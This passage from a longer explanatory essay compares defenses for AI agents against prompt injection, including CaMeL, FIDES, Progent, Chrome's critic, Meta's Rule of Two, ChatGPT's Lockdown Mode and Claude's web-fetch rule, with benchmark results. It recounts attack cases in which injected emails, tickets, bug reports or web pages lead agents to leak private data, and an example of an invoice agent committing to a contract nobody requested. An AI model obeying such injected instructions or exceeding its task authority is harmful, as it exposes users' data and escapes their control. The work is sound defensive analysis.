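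The 19% is a relative gain, from 24.4% of tasks to 29.0%, for the small model UI-TARS. UI-TARS had three attempts at each task for the higher score but only one for the lower. Both scores also include 30 tasks that the benchmark automatically counts as successes. With one attempt per task and the automatic successes excluded, UI-TARS completed 60 of 339 tasks undefended and 51 with CaMeL-NOVA. It did slightly worse with the defense even though GPT-5, a much stronger model, was now planning for it.

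Performance depended far more on the planner than on the model that looked at the screen. Three very different vision models completed between 65% and 68% of the same 60 tasks within five attempts. When Foerster and colleagues varied the planner on 17 tasks, GPT-5 completed 12 and the other eight models completed between 4 and 10. All of these models are from 2025, so current ones would probably do better.

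CaMeL-NOVA used on average 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. Output tokens, which providers usually charge more for, increased roughly 35-fold because the planner has to write so much code. CaMeL-NOVA still used far fewer tokens overall than a version based on Microsoft's FIDES, which consults the planner at every step and used 29.6 times as many as the undefended agent.

CaMeL-NOVA has no capability policies, because the coordinates of a click don't indicate what the click will do. Misleading on-screen content can therefore still steer the program into a branch that suits an attacker, but only one the planner wrote in advance.

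### An agent that cannot change its mind

Unlike Karnofsky's tool, which leaves out execution, CaMeL's agent can send emails, pay bills and work all night without supervision, but it can't plan new actions in response to the results. It is therefore much less autonomous than an unrestricted agent on the first measure, who chooses the next step after the agent reads untrusted content. It is almost as autonomous in how long it can work unattended, except when it stops to ask for approval.

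The restriction limits an ability that Gwern thought made agents better than tools, that of deciding what to look for based on what they have already found. In the program for Bob's document, the notes still determine which file the agent fetches. But if the notes say that Bob has left the company and that his replacement needs a different document, the program has no instruction to fetch that document instead.

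How much this matters depends on the task. The privileged model can plan most AgentDojo tasks in advance, and CaMeL lost few of them. It completed none of the tasks that Li and colleagues designed to require a change of plan. Screen tasks fall in between. Foerster and colleagues conclude that these tasks depend less on what appears along the way than people had assumed, and the 62 tasks are evidence for this. But the single-attempt result suggests that the planner was often guessing, and that an agent able to look at the screen would not have needed five guesses.

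When the program has no branch for a situation, the user can take over. For example, if a billing service has moved to a new address, the program fails, and the user finds the new address and makes another request. The user has read the unexpected result and chosen the next step, as Karnofsky wanted people to do with a tool. But this can reopen the original vulnerability if the user copies a stranger's instructions into the new request.

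A person can also inspect all of a fixed program before it runs, which isn't possible with an ordinary agent. Karnofsky wanted a tool to display its plans in the same way. Such inspection is realistic for a program with five tool calls, but hardly anybody will read 213 lines of code with 40 branches for a question about the weather in Manchester. Software like *CaMeLoT*'s would have to inspect longer programs.

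## FIDES and Progent: checking each action against labels or rules

CaMeL's agent can't plan new actions once it has started work. FIDES, from Microsoft, and Progent, an academic design, keep the ordinary agent loop but have software check every tool call before it runs. FIDES checks where the agent's information came from, while Progent checks which tool the agent is calling and with what arguments.

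### Labels for trust and secrecy

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that attaches two labels to every piece of data. One marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists the people who may read it. When the agent combines several pieces, the result is untrusted if any piece is untrusted, and only people who may read every piece may read the result. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

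The agent's context, meaning everything in its prompt so far, has labels too. Software can't tell which part of the context led a model to a decision, so FIDES gives the decision the combined labels of the whole context. Before a tool call runs, the software can apply two rules:

- The agent may take a consequential action, such as making a payment, only if it chose the action in a trusted context.
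- The agent may send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize recent emails about a project and send the summary to her manager, and one of the emails contains an order to forward her mail to a stranger. As soon as the agent reads that email, its context becomes untrusted. If the developer has applied the first rule to sending email, the software will block anything the agent tries to forward to the stranger, however persuasive the order was, but it will also block the summary to the manager.

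### Keeping the context trusted

FIDES reduces this problem by hiding untrusted content in variables, as the dual-LLM pattern does. It hides only what would change the context's labels. The planner, the model that chooses actions, can still see any part of a result that the developer has labeled as trusted. The planner can pass the hidden parts to tools by name or have a quarantined model answer questions about them.

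Unlike CaMeL's privileged model, the planner can also *inspect* a variable and read the hidden text itself. Doing so makes its context untrusted, so it can no longer take consequential actions. To avoid this, it can restrict the quarantined model's answer to a few options before reading it. For example, a user might ask the agent to check her three latest emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to her calendar.

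1. The planner fetches the emails, and the software hides their text in a variable.
2. The planner has the quarantined model check the emails for a meeting request, allowing only a yes or a no.
3. The planner inspects the answer, which is yes.
4. The planner has the quarantined model extract the date, time and participants into another variable, which stays hidden.
5. The planner calls the calendar tool with that variable, and the software checks the call.

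After step 3, the context contains one untrusted bit. A strict policy would block the calendar event, but a developer can write a policy that allows an untrusted yes-or-no answer, much like the exception Willison made for fixed categories. A stranger can still put a fake meeting in the calendar, but can't make the agent do something else.

FIDES has some of the same gaps as CaMeL. It doesn't prevent corrupted answers, and an attacker who can see which tools the agent calls may be able to infer private data from those calls. Blocking these indirect leaks would require forbidding nearly all public actions after the agent has read anything private, which Costa and colleagues considered too restrictive.

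### FIDES on AgentDojo

With FIDES's checks on, none of AgentDojo's injections succeeded, while 152 succeeded against an ordinary agent using the same model, GPT-4o. When FIDES hid text but didn't check actions, 21 succeeded, because the planner could still read the hidden text and then continue as usual.

The checks also stopped every attack on an ordinary agent that hid no content, so the security comes from them. Hiding content lets the agent complete more tasks with the checks in place. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed without an attack.

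| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
| Average | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 |

Costa and colleagues emphasize that FIDES's completion rate was 8 percentage points higher than that of an ordinary agent with the same checks. But a company that currently has no checks would compare it with the first column and lose about 34 points. FIDES did worst on travel, where the policy allowed many tools even in an untrusted context, so hiding the text just made the tasks harder for GPT-4o, which often confused variable names.

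With a better planner, OpenAI's o1, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks doubled to 16 points, and current models would presumably do better still. However, no planner can complete a task that the policy forbids. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the first rule is meant to prevent.

AgentDojo's data has no labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This favored FIDES, because a real developer doesn't know where attacks will appear and would have to distrust more fields, which would block more legitimate work. The policies in the test did not check the tools' arguments, so they probably would have missed an attack that only replaced the account number on a bill the user wanted to pay, although a developer could add a rule against this.

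In practice, FIDES depends on correct labels. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the deployed version treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it.

### Fewer questions for the user

A later Microsoft paper, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), compares label checks with human approval. Real products already ask people to approve risky actions. GitHub Copilot Chat, for example, lets its model read freely in the code editor VS Code but asks the user about other tool calls. Software that tracks labels needs to ask only when a call breaks a rule, which makes the agent more autonomous. On AgentDojo, even basic label checks cut approvals by up to a third without reducing the number of completed tasks.

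Kolluri and colleagues then built Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planner has access to the labels and rules and tries to avoid breaking the rules. At best, it completed 9% more tasks without any approvals than FIDES did, and nearly halved the total number of approvals.

Prudentia can also ask the user to *endorse* untrusted data, which makes the data trusted. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. However, a mistake can then do more harm. If a stranger has added an eleventh item and the user doesn't notice, the agent may carry it out without asking again. Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals only in runs without attacks and assumed that the user always agreed, so their results don't show how often people would endorse a malicious email.

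*APPA* (2026) takes the opposite approach. When the software refuses a call, it identifies the missing step or approval that would make the call acceptable. Any approval applies only to that call.

*Flowsh* (2026) tracks labels on data as it moves through a coding agent's command line, where a single command may read and write many files. In one configuration, office-style tasks took 25% longer and command-line tasks 34% longer.

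### Rules that a model writes

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent a list of rules about tools and their arguments, such as "allow Slack messages if the recipient is Alice". Ordinary software compares each tool call with the rules, without considering where data came from, and blocks any call that no rule allows. The agent then receives an error message and can try something else.

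Writing suitable rules for every request would be a lot of work, so a language model does it. It writes the first set from the user's request alone, and may propose changes as the agent learns more. For example, if the user asks the agent to do what is on a to-do list in her email, the model may propose changes after the agent reads the list.

1. The first rules allow only a search for that email.
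2. The list asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's Slack account. The rule-writing model proposes to allow reading mail, looking up the account and posting messages. These are new powers, so the change needs approval.
3. The agent learns the user's Slack name. The model restricts messages to that name, which takes effect automatically.
4. One of the recent emails contains an order to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The agent tries to obey, but no rule allows it to send email, so the software blocks the call.
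5. The agent posts the summary.

New rules take effect automatically only if the old rules already allowed every tool call that the new ones allow. A *solver*, a program that settles logical questions, checks this condition. An injection may fool the rule-writing model into proposing rules that allow a dangerous new tool call, but those rules can't take effect without approval.

With GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On Agent Security Bench, another set of simulated tasks, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded there used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

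These results come from a setting that approved every proposed change, to imitate a careless user, so the solver's guarantee did not contribute to them. The attacks failed because the rule-writing model rarely proposed the permissions they needed. The 1.0% therefore partly measures how well a language model resists injection, as the tests of filters did. Shi and colleagues also tried three attacks aimed at the rule-writing model, but these raised the success rate only slightly.

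When the initial rules stayed fixed for the whole task, 2.5% of attacks succeeded. No attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the initial rules and every proposed new permission, but this reviewer was security-conscious and would never have allowed payments to arbitrary recipients. Only 6% of the proposed changes added permissions, so the reviewer had few decisions to make. That share may be much higher for tasks with less predictable steps than AgentDojo's.

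Progent can't stop an attack that needs only the permissions the task requires. If the rules let the agent post any text to a Slack channel, an injection can control what it posts. FIDES could block the message if it contained data that the channel's members aren't allowed to read, but Progent doesn't track who is allowed to read what.

### A replication on a small model

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues repeated the AgentDojo test with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, as both the agent and the rule writer. They used eight user tasks from each of three suites and ran everything three times. Their own adaptive attack presented the malicious action as a routine step the user had already authorized, to try to get the rule-writing model to allow it. All figures in the table are percentages, and the last two columns show tasks completed under the standard attack.

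| Tasks | Attacks, no defense | Attacks, Progent | Adaptive attacks, Progent | Completed, no defense | Completed, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Slack | 58.3 | 10.8 | 4.2 | 47.5 | 20.8 |
| Office | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 56.3 | 28.5 |
| Mean | 25.8 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 45.2 | 27.1 |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, probably because the polite wording meant for the rule writer also made the agent less likely to follow the attack's instructions. This result is as much a sign of a weak attack as of a strong defense. Narisetty and colleagues did not test algorithmically optimized attacks. They also did not test attacks that used only tools the rules already allowed, which an attacker who understood Progent would probably try.

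Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task, and the agent completed 40% fewer tasks. It halved the number of office tasks completed, even though no attack had succeeded on those tasks without a defense. Shi and colleagues saw no such drop in completed tasks with GPT-4o, so a better rule writer may avoid most of it, at least on simple tasks.

### What the agent can still decide

In the earlier example, the user asks the agent to send Bob a document, but the meeting notes reveal that Bob's replacement needs a different one. CaMeL's fixed program fails in this case, whereas FIDES and Progent can adapt.

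FIDES's planner can query the quarantined model on whether Bob is still the right recipient and, when the answer is no, decide to look for the replacement's address and document. If the replacement is allowed to read the document, a policy that relies on the second rule will let the email through. But the planner can't see the notes, so this works only if it generates that query without being prompted by them.

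Progent's agent reads the notes itself and can change its plan immediately. The existing rules probably don't allow email to the replacement, so someone has to approve the new recipient.

Both agents therefore keep the freedom to search that Gwern valued, and they can try another route when a call is refused. Progent's agent is no more tool-like than an undefended one in how the next step is chosen, because a model that has just read untrusted text still chooses it. Progent limits the actions that model can take. Under FIDES, the planner can either leave the text unread or read it and lose the power to act on it.

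### Open-ended tasks

AgentDyn, the benchmark on which CaMeL completed no tasks, tests whether this extra freedom is enough. Its tasks take about seven steps on average, twice as many as AgentDojo's, and usually involve three applications, such as a shop, a bank and an email account. Li and colleagues tested ten defenses, but not FIDES. The table gives percentages for GPT-4o, except for MetaSecAlign, which is a separate model.

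| Defense | Completed, no attack | Completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 55.5 | 37.8 |
| Spotlighting | 55.0 | 52.2 | 27.6 |
| PromptGuard 2 (classifier) | 60.0 | 20.8 | 27.2 |
| PIGuard (classifier) | 10.0 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| MetaSecAlign (trained model) | 55.0 | 53.4 | 9.0 |
| CaMeL | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Progent | 6.7 | 5.8 | 1.7 |
| DRIFT | 30.0 | 27.1 | 0.8 |

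Progent did better with Gemini 2.5 Pro, completing 25% of tasks, less than half of what the model completed without a defense. Li and colleagues found that the rule writer had trouble assigning the right permissions when there were more tools. Its mistakes accumulated during long tasks, until the rules blocked almost every useful tool.

Vague requests can't be the whole explanation. *AutoDojo* (2026) sorts the same 60 tasks by how much the user leaves open, and finds 18 where the request specifies everything. With GPT-4o, Progent completed only four of the 60 tasks, so it must have failed at least 14 of those 18.

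DRIFT preserved more of the agent's usefulness than the other defenses that restrict what the agent can do. Several of the same researchers had developed it earlier. It sets limits based on an initial plan but lets a validator approve departures from that plan. MetaSecAlign looks even better, but Li and colleagues used only one standard attack, and adaptive attacks had nearly always succeeded against MetaSecAlign.

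FIDES would probably have struggled too. Its planner could inspect a helpful instruction, but it would then need approval for consequential actions, and AgentDyn doesn't let agents ask for it. A product that can ask its user for approval should lose less than these figures suggest. Wang and colleagues also tested eight defenses on tasks that depend on context, and found that none was trustworthy, useful and fast at once. Checks on agents' actions cost up to three times as much as running the agent undefended.

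### Chrome's critic and site limits

Google's Chrome agent also chooses its steps one at a time. Its main check is the User Alignment Critic, the separate model that receives a description of each proposed action but not the page. When the critic rejects an action, it returns a reason, and the planning model tries again. After repeated failures, the agent can hand control back to the user.

Because the critic is a language model, it offers no guarantee like the solver's. Google published no attack success rates when it announced the design, but *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar critic. It checks whether the tool suits the agent's role, whether the action serves the user's goal, and whether details such as the recipient match the request. If it rejects the action, the agent gets one chance to correct itself. Only 0.65% of attacks succeeded, and the agent completed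 just 1.45% fewer tasks. But the attacks were all standard and handwritten, and the corrected action runs without another check, so an adaptive attacker might succeed much more often.

A critic can also catch actions that no rule forbids. In *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, Copty, Haiby and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) note that an action can be within an agent's permissions and still be wrong for the agent's purpose. Analyzing a malicious prompt is normal for a security agent but not for one that handles travel. They give their detector a profile of the agent's purpose, drawn from company policy and the agent's role and configuration. The detector distinguished hijacked runs from normal ones better with this profile than with the raw configuration.

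Chrome's second protection limits which websites the agent can use. Browsers normally stop one site from reading another's data, but an agent that works across sites could get around this, for example by copying a bank balance into a public comment. According to Parker, Google's design gives each task one list of sites that the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. A model that never sees web content decides which sites are relevant, and the browser can withhold everything else from the agent, including advertisements from unrelated sites. At launch, Google had built only a simpler version, which tracks the second list. When the model writes a web address itself, ordinary software allows only known public addresses, because an invented one could contain private data.

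Site limits don't help when the attack and its target are on the same site. If the user asks the agent to tidy her webmail, a malicious message can contain instructions to forward other messages, which the agent can do without leaving the site. The critic may detect that forwarding is unrelated to tidying.

Chrome also asks the user for confirmation whenever the agent is about to open a site on a fixed list of sensitive ones, such as banks, or sign in with a saved password. Before a purchase, payment or message, the agent "will try to pause" for permission or have the user complete the step. On an unfamiliar page, a model sometimes has to judge whether an action is one of these, so an attacker who can disguise a payment as something harmless may also keep Chrome from asking.

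## The lethal trifecta, the Rule of Two and ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

Most of the defenses described so far are available only to people who build agents. People who connect ready-made tools to an assistant can't add CaMeL's interpreter or FIDES's labels, but they can choose which tools to connect. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) advised these users never to give one agent all three parts of the trifecta: private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out.

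### Why data theft needs all three conditions

An attacker can steal data through prompt injection only if they can get instructions to the agent, the agent can read something secret, and the agent has some way of getting the secret to the attacker. If any of these conditions is missing, the theft fails, even if the model follows every instruction it reads. A filter tries to recognize the attack but leaves all three conditions in place.

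The conditions are easy to meet by accident. Email is both private data and untrusted content, since anyone can write to the user. Any place where the agent writes and the attacker reads can be an outbound channel. *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* by Willison describes a case from July 2025 in which a coding agent had full access to a company's database. A customer's support ticket could make the agent look up secret access keys and write them into the same ticket, where the customer could see them. Supabase, which makes the software that connected the agent to the database, recommends read-only access, which closes this channel.

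Many users connect tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets an agent use tools from different makers. Each maker can secure its own tool but can't know what else the user has connected. A single connector can also meet all three conditions. For example, GitHub's connector let an agent read public bug reports, read the user's private projects and propose public code changes. In May 2025, researchers showed that a malicious bug report could make an agent publish information about those private projects.

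Willison listed 17 products in which researchers had found such leaks since April 2023. The companies fixed almost all of the leaks promptly, usually by closing the outbound channel.

### The email assistant with one condition removed

The email assistant from the earlier examples meets all three conditions because it can read the user's mailbox, receive mail from anyone and send mail. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) suggests how a developer could remove each condition from a similar assistant.

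**Untrusted content.** The assistant could process only mail from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. It could still find an old contract, summarize a discussion among colleagues and send replies. But it would have to ignore new customers and delivery companies along with the malicious stranger, so the user would have to read that mail herself. An attack could still get through if a colleague forwards a stranger's message or an attacker takes over a friend's account.

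Removing access to **private data** leaves very little of an email assistant's service, because the mailbox itself is private. Meta suggests running the assistant in a test environment without any real data. A company could also have it answer questions sent to a public address, using only published information. A stranger could still make it send nonsense, but it would have no private data to reveal.

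Without an outbound channel, the assistant could still read every message, search the mailbox and write drafts, but the user would have to send the drafts herself. Her request for a summary of new mail would work as before. The software would also have to block images from outside servers, because in the EchoLeak attack, displaying the assistant's answer was enough to leak data. Meta's less strict version lets the assistant send mail to trusted recipients by itself, and to anyone else once a person has checked the draft.

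Willison thinks the outbound channel is usually the easiest condition to remove without making an agent much less useful. This is clearly true of the email assistant, which can still do nearly everything except send messages. For outgoing mail, it becomes a tool in Karnofsky's sense, because it proposes messages and the user sends them.

As with the dual-LLM pattern, the stranger can still corrupt the summary or use it to trick the user into leaking data herself.

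### Meta's Rule of Two

Willison (2025) acknowledges in *New prompt injection papers* that the trifecta concerns only data theft. If the email assistant could delete messages but couldn't send anything out, it would pass Willison's test, yet a stranger's email could still make it empty the inbox.

In October 2025, Meta extended the idea to cover such harms. Under its Agents Rule of Two, an agent may have at most two of these properties in a single session:

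- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

*Changing state* means making a lasting change, such as deleting a message or paying a bill. The assistant that deletes mail therefore has all three properties, and the rule doesn't allow it to run unsupervised. Meta intends the rule to apply until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection.

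Meta also borrowed from a 2019 rule for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Chromium's programmers may not combine all three of untrustworthy inputs, high privileges and a programming language that allows memory errors. The project assumes some code will contain mistakes, much as Meta assumes some injections will succeed.

Meta gives three examples of agents that follow its rule.

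| Agent | What it needs | What the developer restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | Web pages and the traveler's private details | Actions: a person confirms bookings and payments, and the agent can't open web addresses it made up |
| Web research assistant | Any web page, and the ability to fill in forms | Private data: the browser runs in isolation, without the user's saved logins |
| Internal coding agent | Some of the company's live systems, and the ability to change them | Untrusted content: software filters what the agent reads by who wrote it |

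The limit applies to each session, which starts with an empty context, so one agent can have different pairs of properties in different sessions. Meta also allows an agent to switch pairs within a session if it does so in a safe order. For example, an agent could look up train times on the web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate externally, and only then open the user's calendar. Any injection it picked up online would still be in its context and could corrupt its answer, but couldn't make it send the calendar to anyone. If the agent read the calendar first and then went online, an injection on a web page could make it send the calendar to an attacker.

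Starting a new session removes an old injection only if nothing carries it over. An agent that saves memories could store an attacker's instructions in one session and treat them as trusted in the next. *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), OpenAI's guide for security managers, advises companies to test for such memory poisoning.

### The supervision exception and the unsafe pair

An agent that needs all three properties in one session may still run if a person approves its actions or another reliable check validates them. Nearly any product could comply by adding an approval button, so for the agents with the broadest access, such as Meta's own Muse, the rule's effectiveness depends on the quality of the approvals. Meta acknowledges that users may confirm a warning blindly, and that asking a person may be disruptive or ineffective when an agent works in the background. It is researching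 whether "oversight agents" could take over the approvals, but for now it prefers people and conventional software.

Willison called the rule the best practical advice available, but he soon updated his post, *New prompt injection papers*, with an objection. Meta's diagram had marked the combination of untrustworthy inputs and the power to change state as "safe", but an agent with these two properties can do harm even without access to private data. If an agent answers questions from the public on a company's social media account, a stranger could make it post a link to a fraudulent website. Willison saw no easy fix, because an exception for this combination would spoil the rule's simplicity.

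Whether the agent needs supervision depends on what counts as a sensitive system, a term that Meta doesn't define. If the company's social media account is one, the agent has all three properties and needs supervision. If the term covers only systems like confidential databases, the rule would let the agent run unsupervised and post whatever a stranger tells it to. A cautious developer could treat any system as sensitive if a wrong change to it would do serious harm. That would answer much of Willison's objection, but many more agents would then need supervision.

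The other two pairs can also cause harm. An agent that reads private data and untrusted content can give a corrupted answer even if it can't act, and one that reads only trusted text can still delete the wrong file. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes, spam, or misinformation in its answers, and presents it as a supplement to ordinary security principles, such as giving each agent only the permissions it needs.

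### What ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode turns off

Lockdown Mode is an optional setting that closes most of ChatGPT's outbound channels. OpenAI announced it for companies, schools and healthcare organizations in February 2026 in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*. In June, OpenAI began offering it to personal accounts, including free ones. The table is based on OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*.

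| Feature | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only |
| Images in answers | Limited, with none from the web |
| Deep research, which searches the web at length and writes a report | Off |
| Agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks by itself | Off |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor | No network access, even if the user would approve it |
| Downloading files for analysis | Off, but users can still upload files |
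| Connected apps on personal accounts | No live access or changes where these conflict with the mode's protections |
| Memory, image generation and sharing of conversations | Unchanged |
| Network access in Codex, the coding agent | Unchanged |

Suppose a user uploads a confidential contract and asks ChatGPT to compare it with a supplier's public terms. The supplier's page contains a hidden instruction to open a web address that ends with the contract price. With live browsing, the request could reach the supplier's server, which would record the price. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT can only look for a stored copy of the page. The request never leaves OpenAI's network, so the supplier doesn't learn the price even if ChatGPT follows the instruction.

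ChatGPT has still read the order, so the page could make it describe the supplier's terms too favorably. OpenAI says that the mode doesn't keep injections out of stored pages or uploaded files, and that these injections may still make an answer wrong. The mode would give the recruiter with the CV-scoring system no protection.

The mode also makes ordinary browsing worse. Search results may be out of date or missing, so a user who asks about a delayed train may get no useful answer.

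Connected apps are the largest remaining risk for companies. On company-managed accounts, Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically turn apps off, because some essential work depends on them. Administrators choose which apps, and which actions within them, to allow. OpenAI advises them to avoid untrusted apps and to let an app make changes only if nobody outside a trusted group can see the result. By this standard, an agent could edit a private planning document but not a public bug report. Allowing the wrong app or action can reopen the channel that the mode was meant to close.

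OpenAI doesn't promise that theft is impossible even with good settings, since attackers may find new techniques or unexpected combinations of features.

### A setting for people at higher risk

In February, OpenAI recommended Lockdown Mode for a small group of security-conscious users, such as executives and security teams at prominent organizations, and called it "not necessary for most users". The help page now recommends it more broadly, for people and organizations that handle sensitive data and want stricter protection. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, also mentioned people at higher risk because of who they are or what they work on.

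Willison welcomed the mode because ordinary software enforces it, without relying on an AI that an attacker could manipulate. But he pointed out that its existence implies ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined data thief. This seems right. The default settings include other safeguards, some of them against sending data through web addresses, but if OpenAI thought these were sufficient, nobody would need to give up live browsing.

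It may still be reasonable to leave the mode off by default. Executives face more attacks than most people and have more to lose, so by the earlier break-even calculation, the restriction is worthwhile for them at a much lower attack success rate. It is probably never worthwhile for someone who mainly asks for recipes.

Lockdown Mode depends on users to judge their own risk. A doctor or a small law firm may handle very sensitive data but not see themselves as likely targets. Users can also turn the mode off for a single chat, and will be most tempted to when a task needs the live web. If that chat also contains private data, it has all three parts of the trifecta again.

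OpenAI warns other users instead of restricting them. It puts an "Elevated Risk" label on certain features, including network access in Codex. Developers who turn on network access can limit Codex to a list of sites and certain kinds of request. OpenAI plans to remove the label from a feature once better safeguards make it safe enough for general use.

### Which addresses Claude may open

Anthropic lets Claude browse live pages but restricts which addresses it can open. Many attackers try to steal private data by telling the model to add it to the end of an address on their server and then open that address. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, Claude can open an address only if it has already appeared in the conversation, such as in the user's message or in search results. An address that Claude has assembled from private data hasn't appeared in the conversation, so ordinary software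 blocks it. An attacker can plant a complete address in advance, but that address can't contain data the attacker doesn't yet have.

The software has to track where each web address came from. Anthropic's *Web fetch 工具*, the Chinese edition of the documentation, gives the current rules for developers. The software won't fetch an address that appears only in Claude's own output or in the developer's standing instructions. By default, it will fetch an address returned by one of the developer's own tools, but developers can exclude particular tools because a tool might repeat something Claude wrote. The software also refuses addresses that seem to contain a password or an access key, unless the developer's instructions or the user's message already included that password or key.

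Willison was impressed by the design but noticed a weakness in September 2025. Many developers insert emails or documents into what the software treats as the user's message, so Claude may also visit addresses in that untrusted text. He preferred a stricter option where the developer lists the sites Claude may visit. In July 2026, a researcher found a gap in the Claude app's version of the rule, and Anthropic closed it.

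Lists of permitted sites have often failed too. In September 2025, Salesforce's agent could load images only from approved sites, but the registration of one approved domain had expired. Researchers bought it and received customer data. In January 2026, PromptArmor found that Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account, because Anthropic's own service was on the list. That May, researchers reported that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval. The emails could contain images from outside servers, and loading them when the user opened the message could send data out.

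In all these cases, somebody had restricted the agent's outbound channels but missed one. Lockdown Mode's browsing is easier to secure because the agent reads stored pages and makes no live web requests. Anthropic's approach keeps the live web and accepts more risk. The company warns developers that some risk remains, and tells them to use the tool only in trusted environments or with data that isn't sensitive. This is close to Willison's advice, and suggests that Anthropic doesn't consider the outbound channel fully closed.

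Unlike Lockdown Mode, the rule applies by default. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* record that the company extended it on October 7, 2026, to Claude Managed Agents, a service that runs agents for other companies, to reduce the risk of data theft. This stricter version doesn't count addresses found in attached documents or in the output of command-line or MCP tools. Two weeks later, Anthropic let administrators turn off web fetching for their whole organization or limit it to certain sites.

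### How OpenAI advises companies to limit agents

Companies that build or buy their own agents can't rely on a single switch. In *Agent security in the enterprise*, published in August 2026, OpenAI advises them to begin by working out how much damage each agent could do. The guide uses three terms:

- The *reachable surface* is everything the agent can access, do or contact.
- The *effective blast radius* is the harm that is still possible once the security controls are working.
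- The *maximum completed effect* is the most serious thing the agent can finish before someone or something else has to make an independent decision.

An agent that reads customers' records and drafts replies has broad access, but if an employee must approve each reply, the most it can do with email on its own is write a draft. OpenAI warns that this approval doesn't limit what the agent can read or stop it from revealing the records through another channel. A company should therefore restrict both the data the agent can read and the channels it can use to send data out.

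OpenAI also tells companies to assume that whatever an agent reads is untrustworthy. Under that assumption, one part of the trifecta is always present, so a company has to control the other two. OpenAI warns that an agent with both sensitive data and the ability to send things out could leak that data. An agent can also gain this combination after a company has approved it, because an update may let a read-only connector make changes. OpenAI recommends blocking these new powers until somebody has reviewed them.

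Limiting an agent's reach may not be enough by itself. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent that processes invoices notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. The agent is allowed to pay this vendor, and the price is below its spending limit, so it tries to renew. But renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked it to do. No attacker is involved, and a check on the recipient and the amount would allow the payment. OpenAI's remedy is to give the agent authority only for its task and to require independent approval for any new commitment.

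As an example of an attack, OpenAI describes a coding agent fixing a bug in a project that contains text telling it to install an unapproved package and disable a security test. The agent may well try, but rules on the project itself should block both changes. The agent should also be able to propose a fix but not add it to the finished product. It may still waste time or propose something harmful, but it can't do any further damage.

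OpenAI distinguishes these enforced limits from *advisory checks*, such as a second model that reviews actions and recommends when to ask a person. An advisory check should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically. By this standard, a critic like Chrome's could help flag suspicious payments, but a company shouldn't rely on it alone to stop them.

Under the guide's plan for relaxing the limits, a company starts with a narrow purpose and can give the agent more power as evidence accumulates that the limits work. This avoids part of the weakness in Karnofsky's similar plan, because the evidence concerns the limits and includes tests with malicious instructions. If software can't send files to an unknown address, rewording a malicious instruction won't change that. But a company can't infer much about looser limits from evidence about the current ones,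 so OpenAI recommends a new security review whenever an agent gains new tools, data or autonomy.

OpenAI cautions that if overly strict controls make legitimate work difficult, employees may turn to other agents that their employer doesn't supervise.

### Less reach, and sometimes less autonomy

These measures mainly reduce an agent's reach. The table compares them on the four measures of autonomy introduced earlier.

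| Restriction | Who chooses the next step | Approval | Reach | Unattended time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one part of the trifecta | The model | Unchanged | Smaller | Unchanged |
| Rule of Two, with supervision | The model | A person or a reliable check | Unchanged | Shorter if a person approves |
| Claude's web-fetch rule | The model | Unchanged | Slightly smaller | Unchanged |
| Lockdown Mode | The model, within a single answer | Largely replaced by blocking | Much smaller | Much shorter |
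| OpenAI's advice to companies | The model | Required for serious actions | Limited to the task | Shorter if approvals are frequent |

In every row, the model still chooses what to do next after reading untrusted text. CaMeL removes that choice, but a coding agent in a sealed environment keeps it, and could work for hours, follow any clue it finds and repeatedly rewrite its plan without asking anyone. Such an agent would be very safe against data theft, but it would be nothing like a tool such as Google Maps.

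Lockdown Mode goes further because it turns off agent mode and deep research. OpenAI says it disables a feature entirely when it can't provide strong guarantees enforced by software. ChatGPT can still search stored pages and decide what to look for next, which preserves some of the freedom that Gwern valued. But it can no longer complete a job on live websites, so this setting moves it a long way back towards being a tool.

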